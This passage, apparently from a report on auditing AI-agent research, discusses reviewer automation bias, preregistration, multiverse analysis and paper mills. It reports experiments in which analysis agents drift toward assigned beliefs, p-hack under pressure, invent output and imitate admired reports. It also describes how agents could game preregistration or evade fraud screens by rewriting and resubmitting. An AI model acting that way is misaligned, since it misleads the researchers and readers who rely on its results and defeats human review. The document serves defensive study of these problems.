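### Automation bias

People who supervise a machine may accept its output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Time pressure should make this worse, because checking is the easiest step to skip and shortage of time is one of the strongest causes of human error in HEART's figures. The software company's records fit that explanation, but we can't tell from them whether the busier reviewers missed more errors.

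Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. An auditor with weaker skills recognises fewer errors and so needs a larger sample. Some researchers also now read little raw code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, for example, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

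In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose auditing the people responsible for AI-generated work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask its human contributors to explain, without help from AI, its design and how it works. If they couldn't, work on the research would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem.

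Sampling works well here because a director who signs one study without reading it probably does so often. A director who understands only half of the studies they sign has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten random audits (0.5^10). But these audits test only understanding, and a director can understand a study thoroughly and still believe its wrong conclusion.

### Making better use of reviewers' time

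The simplest remedy is to limit submissions to the number reviewers can read, much as NIH limits grant applications. But a limit excludes good studies along with bad ones, and it lets the laboratory choose what reviewers see. If a laboratory runs 20 studies for every one it may submit, it will be tempted to send the one with the most impressive result, which may be due to an error. Reviewers would need a record of the other 19 to judge it.

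Another remedy is to audit the studies whose errors would matter most, as in risk-based monitoring. Suppose important decisions depend on 300 of the 10,000 studies, and these are as likely to be defective as the rest. Auditing all 300 would find the three or so defective ones. A random sample of 300 from the whole output would include only about nine of the important studies and would probably miss all three defective ones.

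Auditing by consequence provides no information about the other 9,700 studies, about 97 of which are bad. It also depends on knowing in advance which studies matter, and a minor study can become important when somebody later builds on it. The laboratory can recover some of the missing information by also auditing 29 of the remaining studies at random. These audits would have a 95% chance of revealing an obvious error that affects a tenth of the remaining studies.

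Agents could also screen the studies first, leaving people to audit those the agents flag. If the agents performed like Luo and colleagues' automated auditor, which caught 78.3% of flawed projects and flagged 30.0% of sound ones, they would flag about 3,050 of the 10,000 studies, including 78 of the 100 bad ones. People who then audited 300 of the flagged studies would find about eight bad ones instead of three. This improvement is much smaller than the auditor's catch rate might suggest because most of the flagged studies are sound.

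The audit also becomes less independent, because the auditing model may miss the same errors as the model that did the research. About 22 bad studies would be among the nearly 7,000 that the auditor passed, where people would have little reason to look. Even if all 22 shared one obvious error, people would have to audit about 960 randomly chosen passed studies to have a 95% chance of finding it. Simple programs are safer for checks that don't require judgement, such as whether a data file has changed or a reported number matches the log. They can run on every study, so the laboratory doesn't need to sample for those checks.

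## Preregistration when an agent can run thousands of analyses

A program that compares reported numbers with the log will pass a study in which an agent tried a hundred analyses and reported the most striking one. The reported number is accurate, but readers don't know how many other results the agent could have reported from the same data.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound slows growth in rats. It must decide whether to count animals that died early, whether to compare final weights or growth rates, and whether to adjust for litter. A specification is one complete set of such choices. Seven choices with two options each give 128 specifications (2^7), and a toxicologist could probably defend most of them. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible specifications, which can lead to different results.

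The usual safeguard is preregistration, a public, dated commitment to hypotheses and analyses made before researchers see the data. Good Laboratory Practice similarly requires a written protocol that includes the statistical methods. Both rules work partly because each extra analysis takes effort, and agents have removed most of that effort.

### How a search produces false positives

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. One test of a harmless compound therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. For n independent such tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^n.

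Specifications applied to one dataset give correlated results because they use the same animals. If the treated rats happened to be small from the start, they will look small in most of the 128 specifications. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the test statistics of any two specifications.

| Number of tests | False positive if independent | False positive if correlated at 0.9 |
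|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 22% |

Closely related specifications produce far fewer false positives than independent ones, but searching through 100 related specifications still raises the false positive rate more than fourfold. A researcher can search without intending to deceive. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The AI scientist systems that picked experiments by their test scores were also searching, because their software worked that way.

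### Agents that start with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief stated in an agent's instructions affects what the agent reports. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 others the opposite, and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before designing the next ten. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

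On the immigration question, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and teams with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite. The agents split in the same way, and the gap between their average estimates was 72% as wide as the human gap.

When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real effect, agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite results. The gap between their results was about 40% as wide as with the original data.

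The logs show how this happened. Two agents found nearly the same small negative association in their first, simple analyses. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it, and added controls. Either response would look reasonable in a paper. Pro-immigration agents also used measures of recent migration more often. Specifications based on these measures tended to give positive results, while those based on the share of immigrants in the population tended to give negative ones.

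Most of these analyses passed review. A model from a different developer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). They saw a summary about as detailed as a published methods section, which didn't mention the other 99 specifications. Passing doesn't prove that an analysis was sound, since the human reviewers often disagreed. But the pass rates for opposite beliefs were similar, so stricter reviewing would probably not have removed the gap.

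The experiment encouraged the agents to search by instructing them to vary their choices widely, recall their perspective before each round and trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. An agent given only one vague hint by its user might drift much less.

### Agents that a user pushes towards a result

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) compared hints with open pressure. Their agents ran on four models from 2025 and tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams had asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias.

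The researchers had every agent estimate the same quantity but varied the instructions. The mildest versions called the hypothesis implausible or plausible. Stronger versions told the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the strongest openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts excluded about a third of the 4,946 runs for failures such as invented output or the wrong target quantity. Support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The auditor excluded more than half of the runs with the strongest instruction and about a fifth of those with the sceptical one. These exclusions reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't eliminate it.

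Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Miao and colleagues, however, found a clear effect from beliefs alone, even when they also fixed the target quantity. Their agents had ten rounds to act on those beliefs, which may explain the discrepancy, but the two experiments also used different models, questions and measures of bias. It seems safest for a laboratory to treat a stated belief as a possible source of bias and an instruction to find support for a hypothesis as a near-certain one.

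### Agents without an assigned view

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them an opinion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trends in the market for one American stock fund, using about 7 billion rows of trading data. The experiment copied a study in which 164 human teams did an estimated 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

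Agents disagreed about whether trading volume had grown mostly because some measured it in dollars and others counted shares. Both measures are legitimate, but agents using dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while agents counting shares found a fall of about 4.6%. When agents tested market efficiency, 87% of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, and all of those running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another.

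Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from other agents. In response, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same because the changes had no common direction. Finally, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that moved to the same family of measures, the spread fell by 80 to 99%.

For the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They gave no analytical reason, so the switches look like imitation. In early trials, some agents had found and copied other agents' output, so the researchers isolated the agents. A laboratory that shows its agents an admired report could therefore get a hundred matching analyses without any new evidence that the report is right.

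### What preregistration assumes

Preregistration separates predictions from explanations that researchers think of afterwards. Medicine adopted it first, and the American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, now has over half a million entries. Psychology followed after many of its published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. This is expected if preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, and that AI research venues did not require it.

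The experiment with opposite beliefs suggests that the basic idea of preregistration suits agents well. In the first round, before the agents had seen any results, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap grew as they saw more results, and grew again when they picked one to report. An agent that had committed to a single specification before the first round would have had little opportunity to favour its side.

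A registration is evidence of a prior commitment to an analysis plan only if the researchers have not seen the data, looking at the data takes substantial resources, and each registration is a real commitment.

A registry's time stamp proves when somebody filed a plan, but not when they first analysed the data. This hardly matters for a new rat feeding study, because the data do not exist yet. But if the data come from an existing survey, an agent can try 100 specifications in a quarter of an hour, pick the best and register it the same afternoon. The registered analysis is then certain to succeed, because it repeats one the agent has already run on the same data.

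An agent may also have been trained on the published results for the dataset it is given. In their pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published findings on football referees instead of analysing the data. A model trained on papers about a dataset could write an analysis plan that fits the data, perhaps without either the model or its user detecting it.

A human analyst needs days or weeks of coding to peek at the results of 100 specifications, and colleagues may notice. With the agents in the experiments, each specification cost less than two cents. At that price, the roughly $85,000 that GLP once added to the cost of a long rat study would pay for about five million specifications.

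The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search widely without the paper showing it. Horton's argument is stronger for experiments in which a sceptic can cheaply collect fresh responses from a model, but weak for a fixed dataset, where a sceptic can rerun the analysis but can't get new data.

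Registering a plan used to take enough work that few people registered one they did not intend to follow, so registration was a sign of real commitment. An agent could register 1,000 plans overnight. If none of the predicted effects exists, about 50 of the plans will still produce a statistically significant result at a 5% threshold, and a laboratory could publish one of those as a confirmed prediction with a genuine time stamp.

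Readers could correct for this if they knew the total number of plans. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by that number, which here gives 0.005%. Registries could help by showing how many plans the same institution has filed for the same dataset, although a determined laboratory could spread its plans over several accounts.

Registered reports are harder to exploit this way. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so authors gain less from a striking result. Each plan also takes up reviewers' time, which limits how many a laboratory can get accepted. But registered reports add work for already overloaded reviewers, and a journal still can't tell whether the authors have analysed existing data.

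### Sealed data and complete logs

The most direct repair is to keep some or all of the data where the agent can't reach it. An independent custodian could give the agent half of a dataset and seal the rest. The agent explores its half freely, the laboratory registers one specification, and the custodian runs that specification once on the sealed half. The chance of a false positive on this last test returns to 5%, however many specifications the agent tried. The custodian has to count the attempts, because 20 independent tests on the sealed half would raise the chance of at least one false positive to 64%.

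Sealing half the data increases the standard error of each estimate by about 41%, and a careless split may offer little protection. In the immigration surveys, everyone interviewed in one country in one year shares the same immigration figure. If the custodian divided the respondents at random, a chance association across countries would appear in both halves. The custodian would have to seal whole countries or survey years instead.

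Sealed data also protect only against results that arise by chance. If one measure of immigration consistently gives negative results and another gives positive ones, each will probably do the same in the sealed half. A custodian cannot seal findings that a model has already read in training, so data collected after the model's release are safer.

A second fix is to log every specification the agent runs, including those it abandons. This improves on human research, where most discarded analyses leave no record. But a researcher can explore the data unlogged on a private computer, then start a logged session and tell the agent which specification to run. The log is more trustworthy if the data's custodian keeps it and the data are available nowhere else.

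A log also lets a laboratory replay the agent's search and correct for it, which is impossible with people. The laboratory could shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, give the shuffled copy to the same agent with the same instructions, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 200 of the replays produced a result as strong as the original, the search alone would have a 20% chance of producing a result that strong. At $1.68 a run, the replays would cost about $1,680. The estimate would be wrong if a person had steered the original search in ways the instructions don't record.

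### What to write in a registration

Vaccaro designed a registration template for experiments on AI agents, such as tests of whether language models share human biases. Researchers state the exact model version, its settings and the full text of the prompts. They also state how they will handle refusals and malformed answers, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. If later steps depend on early results, they write the decision rules in advance. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and confirm that data collection has not begun.

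Most of this would also suit agents that act as analysts. A laboratory could register the model, its instructions, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which run to report. The last two matter most, because a laboratory that registers the instructions but not the number of runs can keep rerunning the agent until it gets an answer it likes.

Researchers can get around preregistration by exploring the data first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro answers that the template requires them to disclose pilot tests, and that making a false statement on record is riskier than saying nothing. This requirement helps with people who would omit something but wouldn't lie about it. An agent that fills in the form takes no such risk, so a person has to make the statement. The statement would be much stronger if it could be checked against a custodian's log.

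Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro's own demonstration supports this. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it, in 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and other choices. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than is typical in people. A researcher could select three models that show anchoring from a set of nine and report only those three, which would look like a robustness check. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can instead register a set of specifications, along with a rule for combining the results.

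### Reporting every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the defensible specifications and report the whole distribution of results. This used to take too much work for most teams. Gao and Xiao had agents do it for ten published management-journal papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. One agent listed the choices the authors could have made. A second rejected invalid options and chose the appropriate significance test before anyone had seen a result. A third wrote and ran the code, and a fourth reviewed it.

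The agents reproduced all ten papers' main estimates, but some conclusions held up much better than others. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. In two others, no specification supported the published conclusion. Five papers made explicit claims about robustness or diagnostic checks that their own data did not support, and a single registered analysis could not have shown readers any of these results.

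The share of specifications that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. For one paper, 91 of 192 specifications gave a significant effect in the published direction, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the supposed cause had occurred. An agent can also easily inflate the share. If five of ten specifications support a claim, the agent can add 90 trivial variations on those five and report 95% support.

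*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) accepts multiverse analysis for description but calls its use for formal inference contentious. It recommends reporting each specification separately and correcting for the number of tests, and advises against averaging across specifications in most cases. This makes sense for the trading data, where averaging a rise in dollars with a fall in shares would answer neither question.

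### The m-value and whose choices count

A reader with a single published result may want to know how unusual it is among the results the authors could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, as a measure of this. The p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that chance might have produced. The m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses. It is defined relative to a reference set of acceptable specifications:

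m-value = 2 × the smaller of the share of results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it

If 20 of 1,000 specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. A result picked at random from the reference set would have an m-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

Agentic Bootstrap is a method for building the reference set of specifications. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers, two with opposite views on the question and one with no stated view. Several agents are given each description and analyse the data, and the software records every specification they try. A reviewer model removes the specifications with major errors, and the rest form the reference set. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 remained after review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate.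 The cost was about $100.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from the 42 human teams. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of all the specifications and for 40% of those with statistically significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

Another possible explanation is that people try things that agents don't. About 20% of the human specifications used types of statistical model that the agents never produced. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a linear trend, and none used the approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, although the wording of the task may have favoured a trend. If the agents' results cover a narrower range than people's, honest human results will look extreme more often than 5% of the time.

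The reference set can also be manipulated. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that adding an extreme persona can make an unusual result look ordinary. Suppose 10 of 1,000 specifications are at least as negative as the reported result, which gives an m-value of 2 × 10/1,000, or 0.02. Someone then adds 500 specifications from agents with a very strong anti-immigration belief, and 100 of these are at least as negative. The m-value rises to 2 × 110/1,500, or about 0.15, although the data and the reported analysis have not changed. The paper instead proposes comparing a result with what chance would produce if there were no effect, estimated by resampling the data. This needs no reference set, but it doesn't show whether other reasonable analyses would disagree.

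Changing the model made little difference in one test. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with GPT-5.4, and the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was above or below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. But when Gao and Xiao had a second model repeat their ten assessments, the two models reached the same overall verdict in only six. For one paper, the first model adjusted for existing trends throughout, and 10% of its specifications supported the conclusion. The second model never proposed that adjustment, and the share was 46%. For another paper, the share was 38% or zero, depending on which significance test the model considered appropriate.

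An unusual result may also be the correct one. If 98% of agents misread micrograms as milligrams, the few that read the column correctly could have tiny m-values. A small m-value is therefore a better reason to ask the authors why they chose their specification than to reject it.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that no multiverse is "correct" and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. The laboratory whose result is under test should not decide which choices count. A regulator could ask the manufacturer and its critics each to propose specifications, add proposals from several models, and have independent experts remove the indefensible ones before anyone runs them. If the experts can't agree on one reference set, the regulator can ask for an m-value from each candidate set.

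## What paper mills showed about fabricated research at scale

Preregistration and multiverse analysis apply to one finding at a time, but some faults show up only when someone compares many papers. Publishers learned this from paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or formulaic papers and sell their authorship. Mills were overwhelming journals before research agents existed, so their history gives some idea of which safeguards fail when bad research becomes easy to produce.

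### How a paper mill works

A mill saves labour by reusing material. Its papers follow a template, with the same study design and stock sentences but a different gene, protein or cancer type each time. Its figures may come from a bank of images, so one photograph of cells can appear in papers on unrelated diseases. The mill then sells places on the author list. In Superinteressante's *Estudo sugere que artigos científicos fraudulentos estão aumentando rapidamente*, Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin says a place costs hundreds or thousands of dollars.

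The mill also needs journals that will accept the papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, followed a broker called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large index of journals, later dropped a third of the ARDA journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its journals. In May 2021 ARDA replaced a group of dropped journals on its list with others. The articles were often unrelated to the journal's subject. For example, an article about roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

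A cooperative editor makes acceptance much easier. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors whose accepted papers were later retracted more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, for this or related patterns. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. That is a retraction rate of about 6%, compared with less than 0.2% for all other editors. Authors can suggest an editor, so a link between one author and one editor doesn't prove collusion. But one group of flagged editors sent most of their own submissions to each other.

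Paper mills got their papers published at Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, through special issues, which outside editors often run. Wiley reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023) that fraudulent outside editors had subverted its procedures. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) linked an early batch of retractions to peer review rings, whose members arrange favourable reviews for one another.

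### The scale of the problem

Hindawi retracted over 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Hindawi's parent company, Wiley, put its lost revenue at $35–40 million for one financial year. By May 2024, Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers in two years, according to NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

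In 2023, Wiley closed four Hindawi journals that paper mills had heavily compromised, and in May 2024 it announced the closure of 19 more. UKSG (2024) reports that Wiley attributed the later closures to other factors, such as low submission rates, but acknowledged that fraud had affected some of the 19.

Richardson and colleagues also compiled about 33,000 suspected mill papers from experts' lists. The yearly number of these papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific publications every 15 years. Over five years at those rates, suspected mill papers would increase tenfold, retractions would nearly triple, and total publications would grow by about a quarter. But the lists include only papers that someone has flagged, so part of the growth may come from more people looking for them.

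In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers, then used it to screen the cancer literature from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of about 2.6 million papers, or 9.87%, as possible mill papers, according to Business Standard's *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* (2026). The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 16% in 2022.

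A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles a mill's. The low share of papers flagged in the early 2000s suggests that the model rarely flagged genuine papers from that period. It may flag genuine papers more often now if honest authors have picked up the same stock phrases from the papers they read.

### Why reviewers missed what comparison found

A reviewer who sees only one paper can't tell that another journal printed its photograph of cells with a different caption, and won't notice that the paper follows a template. The fake papers in one pharmacology journal took about as long as the others to get from submission to publication, according to *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology*. When the editor or the reviewers were part of the scheme, an honest reviewer may never have seen the paper. *Retracted* (2023), a Hindawi notice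 withdrawing a paper about counterfeit academic journals, acknowledges that the publisher's usual quality checks had missed the problems.

The methods that found mill papers compare many papers at once. Richardson and colleagues built a network of 2,213 papers, linking any two that readers had reported for sharing an image. Papers in the same cluster tended to come from the same publishers at around the same time, as they would if a mill had made and placed them in batches.

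"Tortured phrases" are another sign. Some authors ran copied text through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks, and the software turned standard terms into nonsense, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". A careful reader might notice one of these, but screening software can search the whole literature for phrases found in earlier cases. Richardson and colleagues used such phrases to find at least seven engineering conference series that had an unusual number of affected papers every year they ran.

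Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher whose investigations led to hundreds of retractions, said publishers should treat a tenfold rise in a journal's output as a warning sign, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022).

Comparing research areas can also help separate fraud from ordinary error. Richardson and colleagues found that journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in each of six areas of RNA biology, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% for microRNA and cancer. If careless authors or attentive readers alone explained the high retraction rate for microRNA and cancer, corrections should have been more common there too.

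### The surge of papers from one health survey

Paper mills can also use real data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. The 2021–2023 round has over 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would be statistically significant at the 5% level, and each could become a paper.

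*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. Journals published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to another variable, such as blood cadmium or vitamin C. None corrected for the other tests researchers were running on the same data. When Suchak and colleagues applied a correction for 28 tests, only 13 associations remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction counts only published tests and nobody knows how many others the authors tried. Some papers also used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available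 years.

Many of these papers would pass a check of the records, because the fault is in how the authors chose what to test and report. It becomes obvious only when someone compares the papers.

In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that analysed the same factor and condition in the same survey. They found 411, including 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Within a year, journals published six papers on one combination, a diet and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease. *Frontiers in Nutrition* repeated a combination that it had already published 29 times.

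To test how easily a language model could produce such duplicates, the researchers also had models reword published NHANES papers and adjusted the numbers, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism detector matched 14% to 26% of the text to existing sources, but no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level at which editors start to worry. The rewrites also contained no tortured phrases. The test covered only three papers, and the researchers don't claim these would have got past a good editor.

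The surge doesn't show who wrote the papers. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for it other than authors buying papers from a common source, but they concede that individual papers could come from researchers who used AI to work in a field they didn't know. Someone who gives a research agent a dataset and a vague question is in much the same position as those researchers.

### How long fabricated papers stay in use

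Retraction usually takes about two years. The median time was 22 months for microRNA papers in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 18 months in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, and 805.5 days, or just over 26 months, in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. These figures cover retractions for any reason. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* looked at 204 retractions connected with paper mills or the sale of articles, with a median publication year of 2019 and a median retraction year of 2021. Journals issued 74% of the notices in mass retractions.

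All these figures leave out unretracted papers, which are the majority. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace, and 34.1% of those in the shared-image network. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study that found corrections for only 21.5% of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

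A two-year delay would do far more harm with agents. A group that completes 900 studies a day would finish 657,000 in that time, and at the hypothetical 5% error rate, nearly 33,000 of them would contain serious errors.

Other researchers build on paper mills' results. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed membership of the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers. Citation counts don't help readers avoid such work, because mills can inflate them. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that an analysis of over 33,000 cancer articles found thousands with suspiciously high citations and low readership.

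### Where research agents resemble mills

Singer (2025) writes in *Confronting the inevitable* that the marginal cost of fraud is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. Agents' papers create the same imbalance because agents, like paper mills, can produce them at low cost. Mass production can strain journals even when nobody invents data. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that formulaic NHANES papers had overwhelmed some journals' procedures.

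Mass-produced papers also distort literature reviews. Maupin and colleagues give the example of vitamin D and depression. One careful NHANES paper found that the association between them disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food, but three simpler papers reported the association as a finding. The simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the careful one had two. A reader who counts papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion, and so might an agent that writes literature reviews.

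Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can also count the same participants more than once. If six papers use the same participants and an analyst treats them as independent, the combined standard error will be about 2.4 times (√6) smaller than it should be. AI agents could cause this without fabricating anything, by analysing the same popular dataset for different users.

Pattern screening should partly work on agents, because copies of a model share habits that a program could find by comparing their papers. But while a hundred near-identical study designs from unrelated authors give an editor reason to suspect a mill, similarity is to be expected among agents' papers, so the editor has to find out whether the shared design is wrong.

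### Where the comparison breaks down

A paper mill intends to deceive, and its papers often describe experiments that never took place. If an editor proves that the images in one of them came from elsewhere, the rest of the batch is suspect too. An AI agent, by contrast, may be trying to do the task, and its paper can contain real data, sound code and one invented figure. The agent's user may be able to correct that paper, which is rarely possible with a mill's paper.

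Agents also don't need templates or image banks. They can write new text for every paper, and Abalkina says AI-generated images may already be impossible to recognise as fake. Many of the signs that exposed the mills came from shortcuts that a language model makes unnecessary.

Investigators can trace paper mills through the people involved, including buyers, brokers and editors who cooperate with them. One person with an agent could submit hundreds of papers alone. However, the agent's software can keep an execution log, whereas a mill has good reason not to keep records. If a journal can get a log that the agent couldn't edit, it can investigate a suspicious paper far more quickly than it could investigate a mill.

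### Which counter-measures still work

| Counter-measure | What it relies on | Likely value against agents' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism check | Copied wording | Low, because rewriting is easy |
| Search for tortured phrases | Crude paraphrasing software | Very low |
| Search for duplicated images | A reused bank of images | Low for generated images, unchanged for copied ones |
| Text model trained on mill papers | Templates | Uncertain, and likely to fall with each new language model |
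| Author and editor networks | Several people who cooperate | High against organised fraud, low against one user |
| Identity checks | False names or borrowed identities | High for fake authors and reviewers, none for honest errors |
| Comparison of questions and datasets | Repeated analyses | High, whatever the wording |
| Inspection of data, code and logs | Records the author cannot easily fake | High, if someone independent kept the records |

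The first four depend mainly on fabricators being lazy, and the text model may lose value fastest. SciTechDaily's *Fake Research Is Flooding Cancer Science, Study Warns* reports that three journals are already testing the cancer model in their screening, and quotes its developers as saying that mills most likely rely on boilerplate templates. An agent told to avoid stock phrases would remove much of what the model detects.

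An agent can also keep rewriting and resubmitting a paper. If a check catches 90% of rewritten papers and each attempt is independent, ten rewrites give a 65% chance that at least one version gets through (1 − 0.9^10). Maupin and colleagues recommend a shared register of submissions for popular datasets, which would let publishers see the earlier attempts. The register would have to record the question and the dataset as well as the text.

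Publishers have begun to compare submissions more systematically. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), commissioned by the publishers' trade association STM, describes one company whose auditors look for suspicious networks across its journals. Another company saw a rapid increase in papers based on one type of public dataset, so it set validation requirements and began rejecting papers that didn't meet them, without sending them to peer review. The evidence comes from interviews with publishing staff, who have an interest in showing progress, and includes no figures for the share of fabricated papers these checks catch.

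False alarms are a problem for any screen this large. STM counts 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2024. A screen that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine papers could produce up to 57,000 false alarms a year, and people would have to check every one.

Rules for particular datasets have a different weakness. A journal can require authors to use all the available years, correct for multiple tests and justify their hypothesis. An agent can easily do the first two, which would improve the paper, but it can also write a convincing justification after seeing the result. Maupin and colleagues warn that restrictions may already have diverted poor submissions to other journals instead of reducing their number, much as ARDA replaced journals that Scopus had dropped.

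Mass retraction should still work, because it doesn't require proof of intent. Hindawi's notice lists signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant content and inappropriate citations, and says the publisher did not investigate whether the authors knew about the manipulation. A journal could withdraw papers affected by a faulty model version on similar grounds, if authors had to declare which version they used.

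## Testing a safeguard with planted errors

Publishers who screen for paper mills have not reported what share of fabricated papers they catch. They can't calculate it from real submissions, because nobody knows how many of those are fabricated. A laboratory can measure the catch rate of its own checks by planting errors in studies and counting how many the checks find.

### How to run the test

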